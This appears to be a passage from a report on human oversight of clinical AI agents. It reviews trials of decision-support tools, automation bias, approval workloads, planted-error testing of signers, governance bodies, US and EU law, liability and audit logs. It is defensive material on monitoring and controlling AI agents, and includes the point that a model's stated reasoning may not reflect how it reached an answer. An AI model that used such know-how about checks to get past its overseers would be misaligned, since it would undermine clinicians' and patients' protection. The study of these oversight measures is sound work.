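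*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of almost 40,000 visits to 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to an AI tool that showed them warnings. For the others, the software ran silently and recorded the warnings it would have shown. Independent physicians then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits for errors, without knowing which group each visit came from.

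In the first month, the tool did little to improve diagnosis or treatment. Clinicians with access ended 35–40% of their visits with a red warning unresolved, about the same as those who never saw the warnings. Penda's managers reviewed the red warnings, found them generally sound and began coaching. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool, and every clinician learned how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

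| Type of error | Reduction in first month (95% interval) | Reduction after coaching began (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

These are relative reductions. Based on the published figures, after coaching began, treatment errors occurred in roughly 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it, and diagnostic errors in about 29% with it and 35% without it. The raters counted any clinically meaningful shortcoming as an error, and two physicians rating the same visit agreed only moderately well on whether it contained one.

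Along with the coaching, Penda adjusted the thresholds for warnings and cut the response time to under three seconds, because slow warnings arrived after the clinician had moved on. Any of these changes could explain part of the improvement. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis.

The colours sorted visits by risk. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red warning about treatment, 54% of those that ended with yellow and 34% of those that ended with green. A hospital could reasonably direct its reviewers to red items first. But because a third of the green visits still had an error, reviewers should check green items later, or check a sample of them, and never take green to mean that the decision is correct. Red warnings were also common at the start of the study, when the first warning was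 red in about 45% of visits.

A low rate of unresolved red warnings is also an ambiguous target, because a clinician who obeyed every warning without thinking would have a rate of zero. That would replace alert fatigue with automation bias. To distinguish considered responses from unthinking obedience, someone has to judge the advice and the clinician's response separately.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial that began days after the first study ended. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 195 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The panel considered 716 of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. Even if these included all 232 cases in which clinicians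 ignored the warning, clinicians had followed the advice at least partly in the other 484, and a count of responses would have recorded those as successes.

The trial added no incentives to use the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) was compatible with a modest benefit or none. Some clinicians in the comparison group may have used AI Consult in the earlier study, which would narrow any difference. Penda therefore has good evidence that coaching changed how clinicians responded to warnings, but much weaker evidence that patients recovered better as a result.

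### What reviewers miss in a discharge summary

When an agent drafts a document, the reviewer has to notice omissions as well as errors. In 2025, Stanford researchers tested a tool that drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays for use at discharge. Stanford (2026) describes the drafts as safe and reports lower burnout scores among the tool's users, but the pilot took place on one unit and had no control group.

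TechTarget reported that over ten weeks the tool wrote 1,274 daily drafts for 384 discharges, and that physicians used its text in 57% of them. Physicians gave safety feedback on 100 drafts, noting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in two. They rated 88 as having no potential for harm. One appeared likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators later decided it posed no risk.

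Physicians used 219 drafts and rejected 165, but the 100 drafts with feedback include 88 of the used drafts (40%) and only 12 of the rejected ones (7%). The rejected drafts may well have been worse. The omission figure also includes only omissions that physicians noticed, so the true number can only be higher.

Omissions in a drafted summary are harder to catch than wrong statements, which give the doctor something to check. If a draft gives a potassium level of 5.9, the doctor can look it up. If it leaves out that the patient's platelets fell while on heparin, nothing in the draft prompts the doctor to look. To notice the omission, the doctor has to remember the patient or reread the record, which is the work the draft was supposed to save. A doctor who looked after the patient all week has a fair chance of noticing it, but one who came on duty an hour ago has almost no chance.

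Other evaluations of AI summaries also found omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on chart summaries. Their comments were mostly positive, but they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. One summary also described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate" in the record, an error that could lead to an operation.

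Counting edits is a poor way to measure omissions. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revising summaries for 100 admissions changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of text written by physicians. The study takes this as a sign that the AI's drafts were better, and they may have been. But physicians would also edit smooth prose less, whether or not it was complete.

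Comparing the findings of two independent reviewers gives an estimate of how many omissions both missed. Suppose both check a batch of summaries against the full records. One finds 20 omissions, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's omissions, so probably found about half of the total, which puts the total at about 30. Together they found 25, leaving about five that neither saw. If both tend to overlook the same things, the real number is higher.

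### Symbolic reassurance and the reply

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in a June 2026 *Lancet* viewpoint that human oversight of medical AI works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection" (summary and extracts reproduced in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026, *Who's really in the loop*). They give three reasons. Clinicians work under constraints that leave no room to question the output. AI can amplify existing inequities on a very large scale. Some harms fall on patients who belong to particular combinations of groups, and oversight built around one supposedly neutral reviewer will not detect them.

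A clinician can judge every proposal carefully and still miss a bias against a group of patients. Suppose an AI agent proposes taking patients who speak little English off heart monitors slightly too readily, because their notes record fewer symptoms. Each proposal could look reasonable to a careful doctor, who sees one patient at a time. Only somebody comparing hundreds of decisions would find the pattern, so a better approval screen cannot replace an audit by patient group.

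Abulibdeh and colleagues propose treating AI output as one input to a clinical discussion, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians towards the organisations that build and deploy the tools.

In *Clinician in the loop* (*BMJ*, 2026), Toro-Tobon makes a related argument with a routine example. A doctor examining a thyroid by ultrasound sees what looks like a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary care, but to reject it the doctor must write a justification, reassure the patient, and risk looking negligent if the tool turns out to be right. The doctor may therefore agree with the tool to avoid that work and risk, not because of what the scan shows.

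In their reply, researchers at Duke and Erasmus MC, a hospital in Rotterdam, accept that a clinician's involvement is not enough. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists the four conditions they consider necessary: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene.

The experiments support parts of both positions. Physicians do follow bad advice, even after training, but their behaviour can change. They did better with the traffic light, and clinicians in Nairobi responded to more warnings after coaching. It is fair to call a signature "symbolic" when a doctor gives it in five seconds and cannot open the patient's record, but not when it comes from the pathologists, who had the slide in front of them. The difference depends mostly on conditions that a hospital controls.

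### Designs that might make people check

Showing the evidence behind a proposal is the most obvious improvement, but it can backfire. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians were given 16 multiple-choice questions each. They answered alone, then saw an AI answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

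In 48 cases, the AI contradicted a physician's correct answer with a wrong one. When no source seemed to support the AI, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. This gap is a warning against treating a citation as proof, even though the groups are small and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random. Some of the gap may arise because wrong answers look best supported on the hardest questions.

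A genuine source can be irrelevant to the error in a proposal. The error in Proposal B is in the patient's weight, but a link to a guideline would only confirm that 18 units per kilogram per hour is a normal heparin rate, which might reassure a doctor. An approval screen should therefore show the original measurements first, with their units, dates and the name of whoever took them, and the guideline second. Explanations of AI advice may not prevent mistakes either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not eliminate the effect.

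Asking for the clinician's view first gives them something to defend. Physicians in Chanda's study still abandoned 17 of those 48 correct answers, however, and because no group saw the AI first, the study can't show whether answering alone helped. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested the AI as a first and as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, so the trial supports using AI advice but gives no strong reason to insist on a particular order. Asking first also lets the software record what the clinician thought before seeing the proposal.

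Requiring doctors to give a reason for overriding an alert creates a record, but it does not necessarily make them think about the decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors had to choose a reason when they overrode an alert about high blood pressure in kidney disease. They overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (about 60%). The reasons they chose most often were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, and a hospital could check whether they did. The 98 free-text comments were more informative. Some doctors wrote that they were leaving the decision to a colleague, and others that the patient could not tolerate the drug. The study had no comparison group that gave no reasons, so it could not measure whether the requirement improved any decision.

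Software that requires a reason only for refusals makes approval easier than refusal, as in the thyroid example. For a few dangerous actions, it could ask a question before approval that the signer can answer only by checking the patient's results, such as "What was the last platelet count, and when?" A signer can click yes to "Have you reviewed the patient's results?" without checking them.

Evidence from ordinary practice, but not from trials, supports limiting the number of alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support* cites research in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert as the number per visit rose. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its prescription alerts into three levels. The system intercepted the prescription after 96.9% of mandatory alerts, 54.2% of warnings and 0.99%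 of reminders. The three levels covered different problems, and a mandatory alert may change a prescription without changing the doctor's mind. But the hospital issued 52,146 reminders to intercept 517 prescriptions. Unless those 517 were important, most of the reminders only trained people to ignore alerts.

Planted errors have proved useful for measuring automation bias in experiments. Hospitals could also use them routinely on wards, much as airports project images of weapons into X-rays of luggage, but the trials with invented patients do not show whether this would keep clinicians alert.

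### How much review fits into a night

Time is the easiest of Duke's four conditions to calculate. If one doctor covers 90 patients for 12 hours and the agents on those wards make two proposals per patient, the doctor gets 180 proposals, or one every four minutes. A check that includes opening the record and comparing the important figures might take three minutes, or nine hours for all 180, which leaves three hours for patients. Spending ten seconds on each would take only half an hour, but the riskier proposals would get no real check.

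Sorting the proposals by approval tier helps a good deal.

| Tier | Proposals | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 60 | 1 minute | 60 minutes |
| 3 | 20 | 3 minutes | 60 minutes |
| All | 180 | | 2 hours 17 minutes |

If the charge nurses take all of tier 1, the doctor is left with 80 proposals, which take two hours to check. Each one also interrupts the doctor's other work. If resuming that work takes another minute each time, the total rises to three hours and 20 minutes, more than a quarter of the shift. Holding the less urgent proposals for a few fixed review times would save some of that time.

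The calculation is more useful when it starts from the time a doctor has. A doctor with one hour to spare can check 20 proposals at three minutes each. If the agents send more than that, the hospital must make them propose less, find another signer or accept that some proposals will get only a glance before approval. It should decide this before the agents go live. Otherwise, when the queue gets too long, some proposals will get too little attention, probably those that arrive last.

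### Measuring whether an approval means anything

The approval rate is the easiest measure to calculate and one of the least informative. The table compares two hypothetical signers on a ward where 2% of the AI's proposals are wrong.

| | Signer 1 | Signer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals approved | 99% | 97% |
| Wrong proposals approved | 95% | 20% |
| Overall approval rate | 98.9% | 95.5% |
| Difference between the first two rows | 4 points | 77 points |

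The two would look almost the same on a monthly report. The last row separates them because it measures how much the signer's answer depends on whether the proposal is right. It is zero for someone who approves everything and for someone who refuses everything. A hospital needs both rates to calculate it, so counting caught errors is not enough.

To measure how often signers approve wrong proposals, the hospital can plant some. They should resemble mistakes agents actually make, such as a weight in the wrong unit, a result from another patient, or a summary that leaves out the low platelet count. The server must be unable to activate them, and the software should reveal each one as soon as the signer answers, before anyone phones the ward to act on it. Staff should know that the hospital plants proposals, but not when, and no planted proposal should arrive during an emergency. If managers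 used the results to punish individuals, signers would soon learn to refuse anything unusual.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate here too. If signers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the true detection rate could be from about 67% to 89%. Pooling results from several wards gives a usable estimate sooner, but the detection rate for dangerous actions still has to be measured separately.

Planted errors test only for mistakes that somebody has thought of. Other clinicians should therefore reassess a random sample of real proposals, approved and refused, using the original records and without knowing what the signer decided. The Nairobi panel's method of judging the advice and the response separately would work well for this. Where signers enter their own answer first, the hospital can also count how often they switch from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

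The software's logs can provide an easy check on all the other approvals, because they show how long each proposal was open and whether the signer opened the source record. If someone approves a heparin proposal after four seconds without opening the weight record, the log is enough to show that nobody checked the weight, though three minutes on the screen would not prove that anyone was reading. Plotting these figures against the time of day and the length of the queue would show when signers start approving proposals without checking them.

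A hospital should collect all of this before it relies on a signature as a safeguard, and again after each major update to the agent. If signers approve planted heparin errors nearly as often as correct orders, the hospital should stop the agent from drafting heparin orders until the screen, the workload or the choice of signer has changed and a new test gives a better result.

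## Who sets the tiers and who answers for a signed action

Clinical governance is the set of committees, named officers, policies and audits through which a hospital answers for the safety and quality of care. Its work includes deciding that heparin needs two signers and that an ordinary bed move may eventually need none, and noticing if either decision turns out to be wrong.

### The bodies that decide

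In most hospitals, a medicines committee of doctors, pharmacists and nurses decides which drugs staff may use and on what conditions. It is the natural body to decide that heparin needs a second signer, or that nobody may order vincristine by any route except into a vein. A decision-support committee then turns the decision into software, deciding which data fields each rule uses and what happens when data is missing. This second committee should not set heparin's tier on its own, because its members may know the software better than the drug.

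Nursing leaders decide what a charge nurse may sign and whether the wards have enough staff for the checks. Suppose the medicines committee wants a second signer for every insulin dose, which would add 120 checks a night. At 6.4 minutes each, the average in the Sydney study, the checks would take almost 13 hours of nursing time, more than one nurse's shift. If nobody supplies that time, staff will mostly not follow the rule. Nurses therefore need a vote on these decisions, but they do not always get one. Christopher Lee, a nurse at UCLA Health who helped to write national guidance on AI governance, said the drafting group had to make sure it explicitly named nurses as members of governance bodies (CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026)).

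Removing the signature requirement altogether should need wider agreement, because nobody at the bedside will then see the proposal before it takes effect. For bed moves, that could mean agreement from the nursing director, the doctor responsible for patient safety and the decision-support committee. *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable* (Justice, 2025) reports that the AMA recommends a similar mix of people for AI in general, with executives at the top, advisory councils that review the tools, and front-line specialists who help to adapt them.

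England adds a named officer to these committees. Under standard DCB0129, manufacturers of health software must manage clinical risk and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 places matching duties on hospitals that use the software. East London NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical IT Safety Policy* (2022) requires its officer to be an experienced clinician with current professional registration, and gives the officer a seat on the board that reviews system changes. The board also reviews the hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm patients, and the safety case, which sets out the evidence that the software is safe for a particular use.

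Suppliers can pass some of the risk to the hospital. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, a supplier's safety documents list the controls it has built in and those it has transferred to the hospital, which must put them in place. For example, a supplier might state that its agent's dose calculation assumes weights in kilograms. Unless someone at the hospital reads that line and checks how the emergency department records weights, Proposal B can happen even though both organisations have completed their paperwork.

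The same NHS page calls DCB0160 mandatory, but the legal duty is weaker. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must only "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. After changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026, revised standards could require suppliers as well as hospitals to comply. In 11 focus groups, people who use the standards wanted them to stay compulsory, thought current enforcement was too weak and named AI governance as a gap. A consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* page.

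### One rule change, from request to withdrawal

Suppose the pharmacist catches the wrong weight in Proposal B and the next morning requests a rule to hold any heparin draft whose weight looks wrong. The request describes what happened and names an owner, who will answer for the rule as long as it runs. The decision-support committee should first ask whether a rule is the best remedy. The emergency department should stop recording weights in pounds, but that would not prevent errors in weights recorded at other hospitals before patients arrive.

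The hazard assessment has to cover the harm the rule could cause as well as the error it is meant to prevent. A held draft could delay treatment for a patient with a clot. Some patients are too ill to stand on a scale, and staff in a hurry might retype an old weight to clear the hold. The committee might respond by putting a bed scale on each ward and having the software call the senior doctor if a hold lasts ten minutes.

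The team then proposes that the software hold a draft if the new weight is more than 1.5 times the last verified weight or less than two-thirds of it. Reading pounds as kilograms multiplies a weight by 2.2, so the rule catches that mistake unless the patient has lost about a third of their weight since the earlier measurement (1.5 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 0.68).

Next the team runs the rule on the last 1,500 heparin orders. In this invented example it holds 14, nine with the wrong unit and five correct. Another 120 patients have no earlier weight to compare against. The committee must decide whether their drafts go ahead or wait until someone weighs the patient. Letting those drafts through would leave the rule useless for new patients, whom the staff know least well.

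Named people then approve the parts they understand. The medicines committee's chair signs for the limits, a nursing leader for reweighing at night, and the head of decision support for the software. In England, the clinical safety officer also reviews the updated safety case. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* recommends setting explicit go/no-go thresholds before release. The committee might agree to release the rule only if it holds fewer than one in 200 correct drafts; in the past orders, it held about one in 300.

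The rule then goes through the same silent trial as any block. Johns Hopkins Medicine puts AI tools through a silent evaluation, a small pilot and then a wider release, according to slides published by the Maryland Health Care Commission (2025). A silent trial can expose problems that old orders would not, such as a new scale that sends weights in grams. The hospital still needs the pilot to learn how staff react to a hold, because they never see one during the silent trial. During the pilot, the hospital should keep the previous version ready to restore.

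Once the rule is live, its owner reviews the holds and overrides each month, checking whether the weight was wrong, how long the patient waited and what the staff did. If staff reweigh patients and find that the original weight was right 19 times out of 20, the limit is probably too tight. If they rarely reweigh anyone, they are clicking through the hold instead of checking the weight.

The Johns Hopkins process also includes audits to decide whether to keep, refine or retire a tool. This rule might become unnecessary once every scale sends its readings straight to the record with a unit attached. Withdrawing the rule should require the same testing and signatures as introducing it. The file should also explain why the rule exists, because a later team might otherwise delete it as clutter.

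### When a rule is wrong during the night

A clinician blocked by a rule should not be the one to change it that night. They know the patient and may well be right, but they have already decided that the action should go ahead, and the change would affect every patient in the hospital. If the junior doctor widened the weight limits to release one heparin draft, a wrong weight on another ward could get through an hour later.

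Some rules will still be wrong in an emergency. Suppose an update introduces a mistake into the table of compatible blood groups, and the software blocks group O red cells for a bleeding group AB patient, even though those cells are compatible with every ABO group. The ward should get the blood at once through the laboratory's manual emergency procedure, without waiting for a software fix.

Two people on call should be able to suspend the rule together. One should be a senior clinician who knows the subject, in this case the haematologist responsible for transfusion, and the other a member of the decision-support team who can see what the update changed. Neither should be treating the patient. The suspension should cover only the faulty rule and expire in the morning unless they renew it. Until then, a second person should check every unit of blood by hand. The committee can review the decision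 the next day.

Pausing an agent should be easier than suspending a rule, since staff can go back to writing orders by hand. Any senior doctor, nurse or pharmacist who sees it drafting wrong doses should be able to stop it alone, but restarting it should take two people. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), an online handbook for academic medical centres, recommends deciding in advance when an agent pauses automatically, who may pause and resume it, how staff will work in the meantime and how often to test the pause switch. It also recommends rehearsals, partly because the backup plan may depend on someone who isn't there at night or at weekends.

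### The Joint Commission's guidance and what followed

In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies, published guidance for American hospitals. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* recommends a formal governance structure, a technically qualified person to lead it and regular reports to the hospital's board. Existing committees can handle the governance. The guidance also recommends that hospitals ask vendors how they tested a tool, and that they monitor tools that drive clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork.

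The Joint Commission and CHAI also want hospitals to report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent organisation. Reports could be very important for an error like the one in Proposal B, because every other hospital with the same agent may have the same fault. Reporting is voluntary, which may encourage candour but also allows a hospital not to report.

CHAI (2026) followed with eight governance playbooks on 27 May, on topics such as risk assessment, training and managing outside suppliers. On 1 June, the Joint Commission (2026) launched a certification. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, it is voluntary and assesses how a hospital governs its AI, not individual products. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced that it was the first health system to earn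 the certification. The announcement lists the areas the Joint Commission evaluated, including oversight, bias and staff training, but gives no error or override rates. A certificate is reasonable evidence that a hospital has someone to ask about its AI, but much weaker evidence that it has put heparin in the right tier.

### What the law requires

American law contains a test that sounds like a rule about human approval, but its purpose is to determine which software counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, decision support falls outside the definition if it meets four criteria:

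- It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it reads these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its final but non-binding guidance. The current text, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is dated 29 January and replaced a version issued about three weeks earlier. To support independent review, the FDA recommends telling clinicians which patients the software is for, what data it needs, and how its developers built and tested it. The software should also point out missing or unexpected values for the individual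 patient. In Proposal B, that would mean showing the original weight and flagging its unit as questionable.

The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can pass this part of the test, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the reasoning and automation bias gets worse under pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not defined which decisions are time-critical, though its examples give some guidance. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for certain software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk, unless the prediction covers the next 24 hours. An agent that proposes heparin for a new clot in the lung would probably be subject to those rules. For Proposal A, an agent that analyses the heart tracing itself is a device, but one that reads a doctor's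 written report of the rhythm may not be.

The maker of software that fails the test may have to meet the FDA's requirements for devices, but failing does not make the software illegal. The criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so passing does not prove that anyone reviews its proposals, and a doctor who signs after four seconds does not change its legal status.

The European Union's AI Act regulates oversight more directly. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that assigned oversight to a doctor without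 giving them time for it would have difficulty meeting the support requirement.

Article 14 requires two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd from a camera. Nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. EU law therefore offers a model for a second signer but does not require one for heparin. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had delayed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which generally include medical devices.

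Laws that protect clinicians who overrule an algorithm have made less progress. By mid-2026, American states had considered more than 280 bills on health AI and enacted 29, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Many concern chatbots, disclosure or insurers. Washington's SB 5395, for example, allows only licensed or qualified health professionals to deny requests for an insurer's advance approval of treatment (Holland & Knight (2026)). It does not protect a hospital nurse who rejects a sepsis alert.

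California came closest with AB 2575, which would have barred employers from retaliating against care workers for using their professional judgement. An earlier version, summarised by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), covered workers who relied on the software's output as well as those who overrode it, and required employers to explain each system's limits in writing. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 2575*, 2026). A supporter of AB 1979, another bill that reached final passage, said it would ensure that professionals could use their own judgement when software informs a patient's care (National Nurses United). The Right to Override Act, the U.S. Senate bill described earlier, would extend protection from retaliation to clinicians who are not employees.

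### The dispute over liability

California already prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. AB 2575 would also have prevented them from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the software was a "superseding cause", meaning a later event that breaks the link between the defendant's conduct and the injury. Under the bill, a hospital sued over Proposal B could not have escaped liability merely because the doctor should have caught the wrong rate.

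Nurses' and other labour unions backed the bill, while associations of physicians, hospitals and insurers opposed it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The bill would have made it harder to shift blame onto clinicians, but physicians may have opposed it partly because the version before the committee applied to anyone who "used" an AI tool, which could have included doctors and their practices. The final version covered those who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system.

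People who would hold the signer responsible argue that clinicians who want to keep authority over decisions can hardly disown the ones that go wrong. Margaret Lozovatsky, the AMA's chief medical information officer, told Justice that "clinical decision-making must still lie with clinicians". A signer who could always blame the software would also have less reason to check it. And the signer may know things the vendor cannot, such as that the patient's platelets fell an hour ago or that the patient looks nothing like 176 kg. But the AMA does not fully accept this argument, and has lobbied against new liability for physicians who use AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems*.

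The California Nurses Association disagrees, arguing that developers and hospitals should not be able to use a human in the loop as a defence. By the time a proposal reaches the doctor, the vendor has decided how the agent reads weights, and the hospital has decided what the screen shows and how many patients one doctor covers. A signature can make all those decisions look like the doctor's own. Even the most conscientious doctor will miss some errors if the queue leaves only a few seconds for each proposal.

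The unions have the better argument for errors like this one, where the signer had little chance to inspect the faulty data. Their argument is weaker if the screen showed "176 lb" beside the rate and the doctor had time to read it. The AMA's later framework, which assigns responsibility according to control and knowledge, would divide it in much the same way. The vendor would answer for misreading the unit, the hospital for the queue and the screen, and the doctor for ignoring what a reasonable doctor would have seen.

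Barring the superseding-cause defence would not settle who pays. The patient would still have to prove that the vendor or hospital was at fault, and a court could still assign part of the blame to the doctor. Hospitals often pay for their employees' negligence, but many American doctors are not hospital employees. Professional discipline and criminal charges fall on individuals, as they did on the nurse in the Vanderbilt case, so signers would still have a good deal to fear even if organisations took on the financial liability.

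Under the FDA's test, a vendor that wants its software to escape regulation has to design it so that clinicians can review each recommendation for themselves. If a patient later sues, the vendor can point to that design and argue that the clinician should have reviewed the recommendation. That argument is fair only if the hospital gave the clinician enough time to do so.

### What a second signature does to responsibility

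Two signatures divide responsibility clearly when each covers a different question, as in Proposal A. With heparin, however, each signer may assume that the other checked the weight. If both signed from the agent's summary, an investigator may find that both were careless or that the same screen misled them. The hospital can still reassure people that two professionals approved the dose, even though nobody checked the weight.

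The software can reduce this confusion by recording what each person vouches for. The doctor might sign for the diagnosis, the decision to use heparin and their own calculation of the rate, while the pharmacist signs for the weight, its source and a separate calculation of the rate. Both would then be responsible for the rate, because the hospital wants two people to work it out. A late reviewer should answer only for the review, not for a dose the patient had already received.

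Two signers may deserve different shares of the blame. A pharmacist who entered 1,437 units an hour and refused the proposal should bear no blame if someone then bypassed the refusal. A junior doctor who deferred to a specialist may deserve less blame than the specialist, although a junior's signature is still not a formality. Courts and licensing boards can make these distinctions only if the record preserves them.

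### Reconstructing a decision

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends logging which agent acted, for which patient, what data it opened, when, and what action resulted. An investigator could trace the agent from this log but would need more to judge the signer. The table lists what else they would need, using the example of a version of Proposal B in which both signers missed the error.

| What the investigator needs to know | What the software should record | Example from Proposal B |
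|---|---|---|
| Where the proposal came from | Versions of the agent and model, the full draft, and the source data with units and times | The agent read "176 lb" as 176 kg and proposed 3,168 units an hour |
| Which rules applied | The version and result of each rule, and any suspension | Tier 3, two signers, no rule yet on implausible weights |
| What each signer saw | The screen as it appeared, and which records they opened | Both saw the summary, and neither opened the weight record |
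| What each signer decided | Name, role, login method, time, answers entered and any refusal | Both accepted the agent's rate |
| How much time they had | Proposals waiting, other urgent calls and the time limit | The doctor had 14 other proposals waiting |
| What happened afterwards | Changes to the order, doses given, overrides and the patient's results | The nurse started the drip at 2:25 and the pharmacist stopped it at 2:55 |

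The software must keep a copy of the screen, not just a link to the patient's record, because the record changes. If a nurse corrects the weight to 79.8 kg at 3:00, an investigator who opens the chart next month will see the corrected figure and may conclude that the doctor ignored it. The agent's written explanation is also worth keeping, but the data the agent opened and the commands it issued are better evidence, because a language model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached the answer.

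Like ClinGuard, the system should authorise only what it can log. The law partly determines how long the hospital should keep the log. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for organisations that use high-risk systems, but in England patients usually have three years to bring a claim, and children have longer. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could easily lose the only evidence that the doctor never saw the patient's real weight.

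The hospital also has an interest in what the log contains, because evidence that the queue was too long or the screen misleading may help the signer and damage the hospital. Signers should therefore be able to get a copy of the log entries for any decision under investigation, including the length of the queue. Nobody whose own decisions are in dispute should be able to edit those entries.
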